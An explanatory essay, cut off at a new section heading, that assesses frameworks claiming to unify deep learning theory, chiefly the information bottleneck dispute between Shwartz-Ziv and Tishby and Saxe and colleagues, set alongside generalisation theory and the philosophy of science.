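# Judging theories that claim to unify how neural networks learn

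## What a unifying theory of learning claims, and how to test it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable settings, called parameters or weights. To train one, engineers feed it examples and change the parameters a little at a time so that its errors on those examples shrink. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), uses a small random batch of examples to estimate which change would reduce the error fastest. Engineers found most training methods by trial and error, and it is still an open question why they work so well. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that an answer is emerging, but concede that no unified scientific framework provides one yet.

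Four frameworks have become prominent, each a set of definitions and theorems that its proponents offer as a common account of many learning phenomena. The information bottleneck treats learning as keeping what an input reveals about the right answer and discarding the rest. Proponents of the free energy principle, which comes from theoretical neuroscience, describe brains as carrying out approximate Bayesian inference. The broadest version extends this description to anything that keeps itself separate from its surroundings. Singular learning theory applies algebraic geometry to models in which many parameter settings produce the same function. The theory of infinitely wide networks describes what happens as the number of units in each layer grows without limit, which makes the equations of training much easier to solve. All four contain real theorems, but how much those theorems explain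 about the networks people actually train is harder to settle.

### The generalisation puzzle

A unifying theory most needs to explain generalisation, which is good performance on data not used in training. Classical statistical learning theory explains it by the model's limited flexibility. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out the central result, which goes back to Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1971. A class of models, such as all the straight lines that cut a square in two, has a capacity, which measures how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary labels. If the capacity is finite, then with enough examples the training error is, with high probability, close to the true error for every model in the class at once, whatever the source of the data. No such guarantee exists if the capacity is infinite. The guarantee also tightens as capacity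 falls, because a class too inflexible to fit noise is unlikely to fit the training data by luck.

Neural networks fit this account poorly. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and then trained the same networks on a copy with every label replaced by a random one. They changed nothing else. The table gives accuracy in per cent for small versions of Inception and AlexNet, two networks designed for images, and for a plain fully connected network. All were trained without data augmentation or weight decay, a penalty on large weights that should discourage overfitting.

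| Network | Parameters | True labels: training / test | Random labels: training / test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 / 85.75 | 100.0 / 9.78 |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0 / 76.07 | 99.82 / 9.86 |
| Fully connected | 1,735,178 | 100.0 / 52.39 | 100.0 / 10.48 |

Guessing would score 10% on the test images, so the networks trained on random labels had memorised almost all of those labels without learning anything general. On ImageNet, with over a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network still reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels. Data augmentation and weight decay, the usual precautions against overfitting, did not account for the good results on real labels either, because using them raised the small Inception's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%.

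The random labels in this experiment caused almost no trouble in training. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that they should have caused visible trouble if SGD reaches only a small, simple part of what a network can express, as a defender of the classical account could have hoped. The difficulty extends to any network that fits noisy labels. If some labels are pure noise, so that even the best possible classifier errs with probability *q*, a network that fits every training label has a training error of zero and a true error of at least *q*. The gap between the two is therefore at least *q* however many examples the network has seen, so no theorem in which the gap shrinks to zero can cover this case.

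The classical theory is still correct as mathematics, but its premises fail for these networks. A guarantee that holds for every possible source of data requires finite capacity, but a network with enormous capacity may still do well on the sources found in practice. A vast number of functions fit the training data perfectly, so we need to explain why training arrives at one that also does well on new data. A learner's tendency to pick some functions over others that fit the training data equally well is called its inductive bias. The table shows that architecture affects this bias. Inception and the fully connected network have similar numbers of parameters and fit the true labels equally well, yet their test scores differ by 33 points.

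Researchers disagree about where the bias comes from. One way to test whether gradient descent is responsible is to replace it with "guess and check", which draws random weights repeatedly until some setting fits the training data. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) describes two sets of such experiments with conflicting results. In the first, guess and check generalised about as well as gradient descent. In the second, by Peleg and Hein, it did worse, and widening the network helped only gradient descent. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) instead traces successful generalisation to features of datasets such as scale invariance and higher-order correlations.

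Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, denies that generalisation ever needed rethinking. There is an older family of theorems, the PAC-Bayes bounds and their relatives, in which the number of available solutions does not matter. What matters is how much weight a solution had under a prior, a distribution over hypotheses fixed before anyone sees the data. In the simplest version, for a hypothesis *h* with prior probability P(*h*), *n* independent examples and errors between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

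true error ≤ training error + √[(ln 1/P(*h*) + ln 1/δ) / 2*n*]

If the prior favours hypotheses that compress into small files, a huge network can still get a useful guarantee, and researchers have computed such guarantees for models with billions of parameters. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the explanation depends on the prior. The guarantee is tight only if the functions that fit real data happen to be compressible under that prior, which is a claim about the world that needs its own support. Both sides accept the theorem but disagree about how much it explains.

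### Theorem, bridging assumptions, predictions, slogan

The same disagreement comes up with every framework, and it is easier to follow if one separates the framework into four parts. The central part is a theorem, which states that if an idealised learner meets certain conditions, a certain result follows. Proof settles whether the theorem is true. The second part is a set of bridging assumptions that connect the theorem to networks as engineers train them, such as that SGD behaves like Bayesian sampling, or that a layer of a thousand units behaves like an infinite one. Only measurement can settle whether these hold. The third part is the predictions that the theorem and assumptions together yield about networks that somebody could train and examine. The fourth is the slogan people use for the whole framework, such as "learning is compression" or "the brain minimises free energy".

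The classical theory shows that a theorem can hold even when the assumption used to apply it to neural networks is false. Its theorem links low capacity to a small gap between training error and true error. The assumption was that the functions SGD can reach form a low-capacity class. If so, a network that does well on real labels should fail to fit random ones. Zhang and colleagues found that such a network can fit random labels too, so the assumption was wrong.

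Occam's razor also survived as a slogan, though Sterkenburg and colleagues think it should not have survived so easily. Newer accounts again credit generalisation to simplicity, but they mean the simplicity of an individual function, such as small weights, smoothness or a short description. The old theorem linked generalisation to the capacity of a whole class of functions. A small class has low capacity even if every function in it is complicated, while the family of sine curves sin(α*x*) has infinite capacity even though each curve is specified by a single number. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of individual functions to generalisation in the same way. The newer accounts may still be right, but the old theorem does not support them.

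A proof is not evidence for a slogan, because evidence for a claim is something we would expect more if the claim were true than if it were false, and a theorem is true either way. Vapnik and Chervonenkis's result would still be provable if every neural network ever built had failed on new data. A proof does help someone who already has grounds for believing the bridging assumptions, by showing what else follows from them, but the evidence then comes from those grounds. Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, makes this point in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. Watanabe's theorem concerns which parameter settings come to dominate as data accumulate. Skalse argues that it bears on generalisation only if those settings also correspond to simple functions, which the theorem does not establish.

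### Prediction, retrodiction and redescription

Theorists can adjust their bridging assumptions, so it matters whether the derivation or the result came first. A prediction is stated before anyone knows the result, and a retrodiction derives a result already known. A theorist who knows the result can, in good faith, try different idealisations until one gives the right number, and the reader sees only the one that worked.

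The philosopher Karl Popper gave the classic statement of this worry. In *Science*, Popper (1957) recalls that, as a young man in Vienna, he told the psychologist Alfred Adler about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained it at once without having seen the child. Popper came to see this ease as a weakness. Adler's theory and Freud's could each explain both a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who dies trying to save the child. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that starlight passing near the sun would bend, and the 1919 eclipse observations could have shown that it did not. Popper concluded that confirmations count only when they come from risky predictions, and that a good theory rules out some observations. He also warned that admirers of a refuted theory can always save it by adding an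 assumption after the fact, but that doing so lowers its scientific standing.

By this standard, the claim that "networks learn by compressing their inputs" can be proved wrong only once somebody specifies how to measure the compression and when in training it should appear, as the information-plane experiment did for the information bottleneck.

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who built on Popper's work, thought this was too quick a way to judge whole theories. Scientists routinely keep good theories despite contrary facts. When Newton published his theory of gravitation, everyone knew that it could not properly explain the moon's motion. *Science and Pseudoscience* (Lakatos, 1973) proposes judging a research programme, which has a hard core that its supporters defend and a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses that they revise. If a planet strays from its calculated path, a Newtonian keeps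 the law of gravitation and postulates an unseen planet. Such a move is respectable if it leads to new facts. Halley, for example, used Newton's theory to calculate the return of a comet, which came back as predicted after both men had died. A programme degenerates when its supporters only adjust it to facts that others have found. The longer treatment, *Science as Successful Prediction* (Lakatos, 1970), uses the phrase "content-decreasing (linguistic) reinterpretation" for the emptiest kind of adjustment, which resolves a contradiction by changing the meanings of words.

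Lakatos is more generous than Popper to theories that explain facts already known. He counted such "postdiction" as a form of prediction, and asked whether the rival theory made the fact improbable or even forbade it. A theory of learning can therefore gain support from explaining a known result, if the derivation left no room for adjustment and rival theories make the result surprising. Lakatos also wanted critics to treat young programmes leniently, for decades if necessary, and held that nothing refutes a theory until a better one appears. That is a fair reason to keep working on a framework, but not to rely on its conclusions in the meantime.

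A proponent may answer that, prediction aside, a theory has merit if it brings scattered facts under one account. The philosopher Philip Kitcher developed this idea in detail in *Explanatory Unification and Causal Structure* (1989). He argues that science explains by deriving descriptions of many phenomena from the same few patterns of argument. A pattern is a schematic derivation with blanks and instructions for filling them. The best set uses the fewest patterns to reach the most conclusions, and its patterns must also be stringent, meaning that they put real restrictions on what can go into the blanks.

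Stringency is needed because the pattern "A, therefore A" derives every accepted fact from itself, which is the greatest possible unification but explains nothing. Kitcher's earlier paper, *Explanatory Unification* (1981), addressed this problem by rejecting patterns whose vocabulary is "idling", meaning that one could derive any sentence at all by changing the filling instructions. *Explanation and determination* (Gijsbers, 2011) shows that this fails. "X is bigger than the moon, therefore X is bigger than the moon" is just as empty, yet it passes Kitcher's test because it cannot yield every sentence. Gijsbers finds more promise in an account by Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert, who count what a theory leaves underived. On their account, each new basic hypothesis counts against a theory unless it allows enough facts that people previously had to take as given to be derived. Gijsbers doubts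 that even this amounts to a theory of explanation, but it does distinguish two kinds of unification. Unifying by derivation reduces the number of facts that one must simply accept, while unifying by redescription restates those facts in a common vocabulary without reducing their number.

### Why the frameworks look alike

Theories of learning are especially easy to redescribe because they use the same few quantities. An example with two coins is enough to define most of these quantities. One coin lands heads 80% of the time and the other 20%. Someone picks a coin at random, tosses it once and gets heads. The task is to infer which coin they picked.

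*Entropy*, H = −Σ *p* ln *p*, measures the uncertainty in a probability distribution. Before the toss each coin has probability 0.5, so the entropy is 0.693 nats, the unit for natural logarithms, or one bit in base 2. The *posterior* is the distribution over hypotheses given the data. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the likelihood, here 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and rescales the results to sum to one, which gives (0.8, 0.2). The entropy of this posterior is 0.500 nats. Tails would have given (0.2, 0.8), which has the same entropy, so learning the outcome removes 0.193 nats on average. This is the *mutual information* between coin and toss, the average amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other.

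The *KL divergence*, D(*q*‖*p*) = Σ *q* ln(*q*/*p*), measures how far a distribution *q* is from another distribution *p*. It is zero only when the two are equal. For *q* = (0.5, 0.5) and *p* = (0.8, 0.2), it is 0.223 nats. Swapping *q* and *p* gives 0.193 nats, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

For a network, each hypothesis is a setting of the parameters. The *loss landscape* is the training loss viewed as a surface over all these settings. In classification, the loss is usually the average negative log probability the network gives the correct labels. With this loss and *n* examples, the posterior at a setting *w* is proportional to the prior times e^(−*n* × loss(*w*)), so it concentrates on settings with low loss as data accumulate.

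Two quantities called free energy now come in. The *Bayesian free energy* is the negative log of the probability of the data, with that probability averaged over the prior. For the coins the average is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, and −ln 0.5 = 0.693 nats. (That this equals the entropy before the toss is an accident of the numbers.) This is the quantity in Watanabe's theorem. For a large network the average runs over millions of dimensions and nobody can compute it exactly. Variational inference is a way round the difficulty: choose a manageable approximate posterior *q* and compute the *variational free energy*,

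F(*q*) = Σ *q*(*h*) ln [*q*(*h*) / (P(*h*) P(data | *h*))].

The product in the denominator equals the true posterior times the probability of the data, so the expression splits in two:

F(*q*) = −ln P(data) + D(*q* ‖ true posterior).

Because the KL divergence is never negative, variational free energy is always at least as large as Bayesian free energy, and equals it when *q* is exact. An observer who ignores the toss and keeps *q* = (0.5, 0.5) has F = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.916 nats. This exceeds 0.693 by 0.223, the divergence computed above. Changing *q* to (0.8, 0.2) removes the excess. In *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, Millidge (2021) describes the principle's core postulate as the claim that complex systems can be seen as performing this kind of inference and minimising variational free energy.

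F can also be written as the average misfit to the data plus the divergence of *q* from the prior. This form resembles a PAC-Bayes bound, which adds a term that grows with the same kind of divergence to the training error. Wilson notes that the probability of the data under the prior corresponds directly to such a bound. This form of F also resembles the information bottleneck, which trades off a representation's usefulness for prediction against the information it retains about the input. Someone who saw the formulas side by side could easily mistake them for a single theory.

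However, this identity holds for every prior, every likelihood and every *q*, so we can't use it to learn about any particular network. A network that has memorised random labels satisfies it as exactly as one that generalises, so it can't explain the difference between them. The symbols also stand for different things in different theories. In singular learning theory, the unknowns are a network's parameters and the data are its training set. In the free energy principle, the unknowns are states of the world outside a system, and the system's internal states encode *q*. The information bottleneck concerns inputs, labels and the activity of hidden layers. The derivation also doesn't imply that SGD computes an approximate posterior or lowers F, so anyone who claims this has to add it as a separate assumption and test it.

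Weight decay shows that restating a method exactly in another theory's terms may add little. Penalising the squared size of the weights is mathematically equivalent to assuming a bell-shaped prior centred on zero and finding the most probable weights. This equivalence may suggest good questions, but by itself it does not change the weights or predict any measurement. The Bayesian version remains a redescription until someone derives a result from it that the penalty did not already give.

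### Four questions for each framework

An assessment of a unifying theory should state which theorems have been proved and under what conditions, including any limit they need, such as infinite data. A theorem about infinite data may be correct and still not explain why networks do so well with few examples relative to what they can express. As Skalse observes, classical theory already accounts for generalisation when data are unlimited.

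It helps to list the assumptions needed to apply the theorem to a trained network, and to check whether anyone has measured how closely each one holds or whether it is only convenient.

Simon and colleagues propose a demanding test, which is to predict the exponents of scaling laws in advance from measurements of the data and the architecture. The loss of large models falls as a power law in model size, data and computing power, and researchers currently obtain the exponents by fitting curves. Wrong predictions would count against the framework, which is the kind of risk Popper had in mind. Simon and colleagues judge that no framework can yet predict the exponents reliably in realistic settings.

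One test of a unifying theory is whether it explains more than the simplest rival. For generalisation, the rivals are very simple. Wilson fits a 150th-order polynomial with heavier penalties on the higher-order terms, and it describes structured data reasonably well but can also fit pure noise perfectly. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical method with no layers to train, reproduces the random-label pattern on CIFAR-10, fitting noisy labels perfectly while still generalising reasonably well. A theory that depends on something peculiar to deep networks therefore cannot fully explain why a perfect fit is harmless. Wilson does allow that networks are relatively distinctive in other ways, above all in learning their own internal representations of the data, and a theory of networks is most likely to improve on a polynomial in explaining those.

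## The information bottleneck: three predictions and their tests

The information bottleneck is a framework for studying a network's internal representations, but it began as a theory of data compression. In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) asked which details of a signal are worth keeping. A transcript of a speech takes far fewer bits than a recording and preserves all the words, but it is no use to someone who wants to recognise the speaker. The standard theory of lossy compression required engineers to decide in advance which details were relevant, by specifying how much each kind of distortion mattered. Tishby and colleagues instead defined relevance through a second variable.

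Call the signal X, the thing one wants to know about it Y, and the summary T. The best summary minimises

I(T; X) − β I(T; Y),

where I stands for mutual information. The first term is what the summary retains about the signal, which counts as a cost. The second is what it reveals about Y, and the trade-off parameter β sets how many bits of cost each relevant bit is worth. At β = 0 the best summary lumps every signal together, and as β grows, finer detail becomes worth its price.

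For example, let X be the suit of a random playing card, which takes two bits to record, and Y its colour, which takes one. Lower scores are better. A summary that records the suit scores 2 − β, one that records only the colour scores 1 − β, and one that records nothing scores 0. Recording only the colour beats recording the suit at every β, because the extra bit adds no information about colour, and it beats recording nothing once β exceeds 1.

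The main theorem describes the best summary in general:

p(t | x) ∝ p(t) exp(−β D[p(y | x) ‖ p(y | t)]).

A signal is most likely to receive a summary value *t* that is common and that gives nearly the same probabilities for Y as the signal does. The derivation yields the KL divergence D as the measure of the difference, so nobody has to choose one. Because the right-hand side depends on the solution, one has to solve the equation by repeated substitution, and must know the joint probabilities of X and Y beforehand. The theorem describes the best possible code, but doesn't establish whether a network trained on examples comes close to it.

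### From codes to layers

In *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) proposed that a network comes near the bottleneck optimum, or at least moves toward it. Each layer receives its input only from the layer below, so by a standard result, the data processing inequality, no layer can recover information about the label that an earlier layer has lost. Tishby and Zaslavsky suggested treating each layer as a summary T and comparing it with the optimum. An ideal layer would keep everything its input reveals about the label and as little else as possible. They drew a hypothetical path for the layers of a typical network but measured none, and they saw no reason to believe that existing training methods would reach the optimum.

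Tishby and Zaslavsky also argued that compression is "necessary for generalization". They started from an earlier theorem about a summary *T* of the input *X*, where *T* has *K* possible values. With *n* examples and |Y| classes, the information about the label measured on the sample may overstate the true value by an amount of order *K*|Y|/√*n*. They replaced *K* with an effective number of values, 2^I(T; X), so each extra bit that *T* retains about the input doubles the possible error.

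That conclusion doesn't follow from the bound. If a representation retains a lot of detail, the bound no longer guarantees that it will do well on new data, but it may still do well, just as large networks do despite the classical capacity bounds. Researchers had to look inside a network during training to see whether compression happened.

### The experiment of 2017

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, chose a problem small enough to list every possible input. There were 4,096 inputs, all the strings of twelve binary digits, which stood for patterns of points on a sphere. The label was a yes-or-no property that stayed the same however one rotated the sphere, with a little randomness added. The networks had up to seven fully connected layers, of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units. Each hidden unit took a weighted sum of its inputs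 and passed it through tanh, an S-shaped function that flattens out at −1 and 1. (The function a unit applies to its weighted sum is its activation function.)

To measure information, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and recorded which bin each unit's output fell into. They counted how often each combination of bins occurred in a layer across all 4,096 inputs, and used these counts to calculate the layer's mutual information with the input and with the label. They plotted each layer as a point on the "information plane", with information about the input on the horizontal axis and information about the label on the vertical. They repeated this for 50 networks with different starting weights and training samples, and tracked the points over about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

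The points for different networks followed very similar paths. For the first few hundred epochs they rose, as the layers gained information about the label. Then they moved slowly to the left for the rest of training, as the layers lost information about the input, although nobody had added a penalty to encourage this.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the leftward movement to the noise in SGD. Early in training, different batches of examples pushed the weights in similar directions. At around epoch 350 the error was small, the batches mostly pushed in different directions, and the weights began to wander at random. They argued that this wandering spreads the weights over all the settings that keep the training error low. This maximises the uncertainty about the input given a layer's activity, which is the same as minimising the layer's information about the input. They also used this mechanism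 to explain why deep networks learn faster. In simple diffusion, the time needed grows exponentially with the amount of compression. Compressing by six units in one go would take time proportional to e⁶, about 403, but six layers that each compress by one unit would need only 6e, about 16.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, an updated version of a 2018 conference paper, sorted the argument into three claims:

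1. *Phases:* deep networks first fit the labels and then go through a separate phase of compression.
2. *Generalisation:* compression causes their good performance on new data.
3. *Noise:* the randomness of SGD causes the compression.

For the small tanh networks, the phase claim was a retrodiction. Tishby and Zaslavsky had expected compressed layers, but the long separate phase surprised Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, who worked out the explanation afterwards. For other networks, the claim was a bold prediction. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby wrote that they were convinced their observations were general, that they expected the transition to be even sharper in larger networks, and that someone should check this on larger problems. Their evidence beyond the first task was thin. They saw the same two phases in networks learning one other artificial rule. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits,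 they checked only that gradients from different batches begin to point in different directions, and did not measure any information.

One of their own results already fit poorly with the generalisation claim. When they trained on only 5% of the patterns, the layers still compressed, but in doing so lost much of their information about the label. They attributed this overfitting largely to the compression phase. So compression could make a network worse, and whether it helped depended here on the amount of data.

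### What the bins measured

An ordinary network adds no noise as it computes, so a given input always produces the same activity. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) explains how this affects the mutual information between a layer's activity and the input. If the inputs vary continuously, the information is infinite for tanh and many other activation functions. If the inputs form a finite list, two different inputs almost always produce different activity, even if the difference shows only in a late decimal place. The exact activity then identifies the input, so with 4,096 equally likely inputs the layer carries log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits about the input, both before and after training. The fall that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby plotted therefore depended on the bins, which they added for the analysis and which the network never used.

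Saxe and colleagues used a three-neuron network to show how binning can produce such a fall. The input X follows a standard normal distribution. A hidden neuron multiplies it by a weight *w* and outputs *h* = tanh(*w*X). The output neuron doesn't enter the calculation. Let T be the bin into which *h* falls. Since X determines T, the information between them equals the entropy of T. With 30 equal bins between −1 and 1, each bin is 1/15 wide. The highest bin starts at 14/15, which tanh reaches when *w*X is about 1.68. At *w* = 1 only an unusually large input falls in that bin, while at *w* = 10 any input above 0.168 does.

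The table gives the result for four weights. It also shows the same calculation for a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common alternative to tanh that outputs zero for negative sums and leaves positive sums unchanged. The ReLU bins have the same width and continue upwards as far as necessary.

| Weight *w* | tanh: inputs in the two end bins | tanh: information (bits) | ReLU: information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
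| 0.1 | 0% | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 9% | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 87% | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 99% | 1.2 | 6.8 |

With a small weight, the outputs of the tanh unit fall into a few bins around zero. At *w* = 1 they spread almost evenly over all 30 bins, and the information comes close to its maximum of log₂ 30 = 4.9 bits. With larger weights, most outputs are near −1 or 1, where the function is flat, and the information falls toward 1 bit. ReLU has no upper limit, so its positive outputs keep spreading into new bins as the weight grows.

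Weights usually start small and grow during training. A tanh network has to enlarge them to compute anything more than a roughly linear function, so its units move down the rows of the table as it trains, and their measured information first rises and then falls. This looks exactly like a fitting phase followed by compression, even though the unit with *w* = 10 has lost no information about X. Tanh never gives the same output for two different inputs, so anyone who knew *h* exactly could still work out X.

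If this explanation is right, changing the bins should remove the compression from the full network as well. Saxe and colleagues first spaced the bins evenly in the weighted sum that enters tanh, which makes them much narrower near −1 and 1. Most layers of the same network, trained in the same way, no longer compressed. They then made the bins as fine as the computer's numerical precision allowed. Most layers stayed at 12 bits throughout training, and only the smallest layers near the output compressed, at the very end.

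The dependence on bins also undermines using information to compare different networks. Halving the first weight of a linear network with one hidden unit and doubling the second leaves the network's function, and therefore its generalisation, unchanged, but it changes the measured information in the hidden unit. Even the data processing inequality, on which Tishby and Zaslavsky based their account of the layers, can fail for binned values, because the next layer receives the exact activity rather than the bin.

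The binned quantity is still meaningful, since it is low when a layer's outputs cluster tightly relative to the width of a bin. Such clustering could matter for generalisation, but that would be a new bridging assumption, about geometry, and would need its own evidence.

### Networks that do not compress

Saxe and colleagues first reproduced the original plot with code that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby supplied. They then replaced tanh with ReLU in the hidden layers and trained the network on the same task. Because ReLU outputs have no upper limit, they divided the range up to the largest output reached at any time in training into 100 bins. Information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. Only the output layer, which still used an S-shaped activation function, showed compression. Both networks did well on test data.

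To test whether this result depended on the tiny network, the artificial task or the crude bins, Saxe and colleagues trained larger networks on MNIST, with hidden layers of 1,024, 20, 20 and 20 units, and replaced the bins with a kernel density estimator. This method treats each layer's activity as if it contained a fixed amount of random noise, and calculates how much information remains despite the noise. The tanh network compressed, but the ReLU network again did so only in its output layer. The comparison rests on one training run per network because the calculation required so much computation.

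On the original task, they repeated the measurement 50 times and tried two more activation functions. Softsign, which flattens at both ends like tanh but more gradually, produced modest compression. Softplus, a smoothed ReLU, produced none. Another method, which estimates entropy from the distances between neighbouring points, again found compression in some tanh layers and none in ReLU layers. The agreement between methods shows that the difference between tanh and ReLU didn't come from the choice of 30 bins. It doesn't show that any method found the "true" information, because they all add noise or its equivalent for the analysis.

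This refutes the phase claim as Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby stated it. They called compression a general property of training deep networks with SGD, but these ordinary networks, trained with SGD, learned well without compression.

### Compression without generalisation, and the reverse

The ReLU networks also count against the generalisation claim, but a defender could still suspect that the estimators had missed something. To avoid estimation, Saxe and colleagues turned to deep linear networks, whose units pass on their weighted sums unchanged. These networks can compute only linear functions, but they learn in complicated ways and can overfit badly. A second linear network, the "teacher", generated the data, with noise added to its outputs. Every quantity here follows a bell curve, so formulas give both the true error and the mutual information exactly, assuming a fixed amount of noise in the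 hidden layer.

A linear network with 100 inputs and 100 hidden units learned the teacher's rule well, with almost no overfitting, and never compressed its information about the input. A second experiment used as many training examples as inputs, the worst case for overfitting in linear networks. The network overfitted heavily, and its information about the input again rose without compression. The two networks looked alike on the horizontal axis of the information plane but performed very differently on new data.

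The original tanh network compressed strongly but overfitted when it was trained on 30% of the patterns. With the first tanh network, which compressed and generalised, the experiments cover all four combinations of compressing or not and generalising or not. Compression is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation. It might still help in some circumstances. Saxe and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that all the inputs in the linear experiments varied equally, whereas in real tasks the inputs that vary most may also be the most relevant.

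A common-sense objection is that a network must discard inputs that are pure noise to do well, and that discarding them is compression. Saxe and colleagues tested this with a linear network that had 30 relevant inputs and 70 irrelevant ones, to which the teacher gave zero weight. Information about the irrelevant inputs rose and then fell during training, as the objection implies. Over the same period, the network gained so much information about the relevant inputs that the total never went down. The network also discarded the irrelevant information while it was fitting the labels, not in a separate phase afterwards. Compression of irrelevant information is the part of the original idea that held up best, and the total that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby plotted could not have shown it.

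### Compression without noise

The noise claim is the easiest to test because the noise can be removed. Full-batch gradient descent calculates each change to the weights from the entire training set, so it has none of the noise that random batches introduce. Saxe and colleagues trained tanh and ReLU networks with both full-batch gradient descent and SGD. The tanh networks compressed about as much with full batches as with SGD, and the ReLU networks did not compress in either case. This result holds even if one fully accepts the original measurements, because it concerns the same compression on the same kind of plot.

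They also found that batches agreed early in training and disagreed later in every network they examined, including ReLU and linear networks that never compressed. This happens because, when training starts with small weights, nearly every example pushes them to grow. Near the end, each example still pushes the weights one way or the other, but these pushes average out to zero. The transition Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby observed was real, but it accompanies training in general and coincided with compression only in networks that compressed for another reason.

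The theoretical argument also has a gap. Even if SGD spreads the weights as widely as the training error allows, that describes how weights vary across many training runs. Compression in a particular network depends on how uncertain the input remains when the weights are fixed and a layer's activity is known. Saxe and colleagues point out that there is no general reason why wide variation in the weights across runs should leave the input highly uncertain within one run. The explanation of why depth speeds up learning relied on the same diffusion, so it lost its support too, as did the 2017 paper's proposal to replace SGD with simpler random methods during the long second phase.

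### The exchange on OpenReview

Saxe and colleagues submitted their critique to ICLR, a conference that reviews papers on a public website called OpenReview. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied there in 2017, before the critique was published. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2022) describe the exchange in *Information Bottleneck*. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby titled their reply "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together". They charged that Saxe and colleagues did not know how to estimate mutual information correctly, and they presented a ReLU network that did go through both phases. Saxe and colleagues responded with the kernel density and nearest-neighbour estimates, and still found no compression in their ReLU networks.

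The charge about estimation was partly right, since the binned values depend heavily on the bins. But it applied to the 2017 experiment at least as much as to the critique. A better estimator could not have settled the matter, because the exact quantity in these networks is infinite or constant, and any value that changes during training reflects an assumption about bins or noise. The linear networks needed no estimator. Saxe and colleagues seem to have sharpened their point about assumptions over time. In their 2018 conference abstract, they attributed the shape of the plots mainly to the activation function. In the 2019 version, they added that the three claims reflect assumptions made to obtain a finite value.

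The ReLU counterexample was the stronger of the reply's two points. It showed that the choice of activation function alone doesn't determine whether a network compresses, and other researchers later found similar cases. *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks* (2018), for instance, reports compression in some ReLU networks, though without a clear link to generalisation. In their 2019 discussion, Saxe and colleagues say only that ReLU networks do not always compress, which is more cautious than their abstract. Still, the counterexample could not restore the phase claim, which was about deep networks in general and so fails if some ordinary networks behave otherwise. Neither point affects the full-batch result, which concerned tanh networks that everyone agreed did compress.

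Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby also reported that trained layers end up very close to the bottleneck optimum. Saxe and colleagues did not test this claim in their critique, though they noted that it could be checked exactly in linear networks. The original evidence relied on the same 30 bins, so it shows at most that the binned layers were near-optimal summaries. In a tutorial that September, Tishby (2018) continued to present this convergence as a main result and the random wandering of SGD as the mechanism of compression.

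### What the press reported

The theory was already famous by the time of the exchange. Tishby had described it at a workshop in Berlin in June 2017, and a video of the talk spread among AI researchers. In September, Quanta Magazine published *New Theory Cracks Open the Black Box of Deep Learning* (2017), which *Wired* reprinted. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, had written to Tishby that the talk contained a really original idea that might answer a major puzzle. Tishby told Quanta that "the most important part of learning is actually forgetting", and extended the principle to houseflies and conscious beings.

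The published measurements came from networks of a few dozen units on artificial tasks. The article reported that the first of these networks had 282 connections. Its larger-scale evidence came from new MNIST experiments that were not in the paper, using networks of about 330,000 connections. Tishby and Shwartz-Ziv had seen the same two phases there, with an even sharper transition, and Tishby said, "I'm completely convinced now that this is a general phenomenon." Readers could not examine those runs. When Saxe and colleagues published their own MNIST results, whether the two phases appeared depended on the activation function.

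The article was more careful than its headline. It said that the experiments showed compression "at least in the cases they studied", and left open whether other routes to generalisation exist. It also quoted Andrew Saxe, who pointed out that some very large networks generalise well without a long compression phase, because engineers stop their training early. Brenden Lake, who studies how people learn, noted that children can learn a new written character from a single example, so their learning can't depend on a long period of forgetting. Tishby replied to Saxe that these networks differed from standard ones, and that the bottleneck bound still described their generalisation better than other methods did.

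Specialists learned of the critique quickly. A blog post of 24 November 2017, also titled *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, summarised it two months after the magazine article. Only a week earlier, the same blogger had enthusiastically recommended the original paper. The original still remained influential. Geiger counted more than 700 citations by 2020, when it had not passed peer review, and the doctoral thesis *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Shwartz-Ziv, 2022) still lists it among the manuscripts awaiting publication.

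## The information bottleneck since 2018: new measurements and narrower claims

The dispute over compression was largely about measurement. Researchers could not improve their estimates simply by aiming for the exact information between a layer and its input, because in an ordinary network that quantity is infinite or constant.

### Why the exact value is no help

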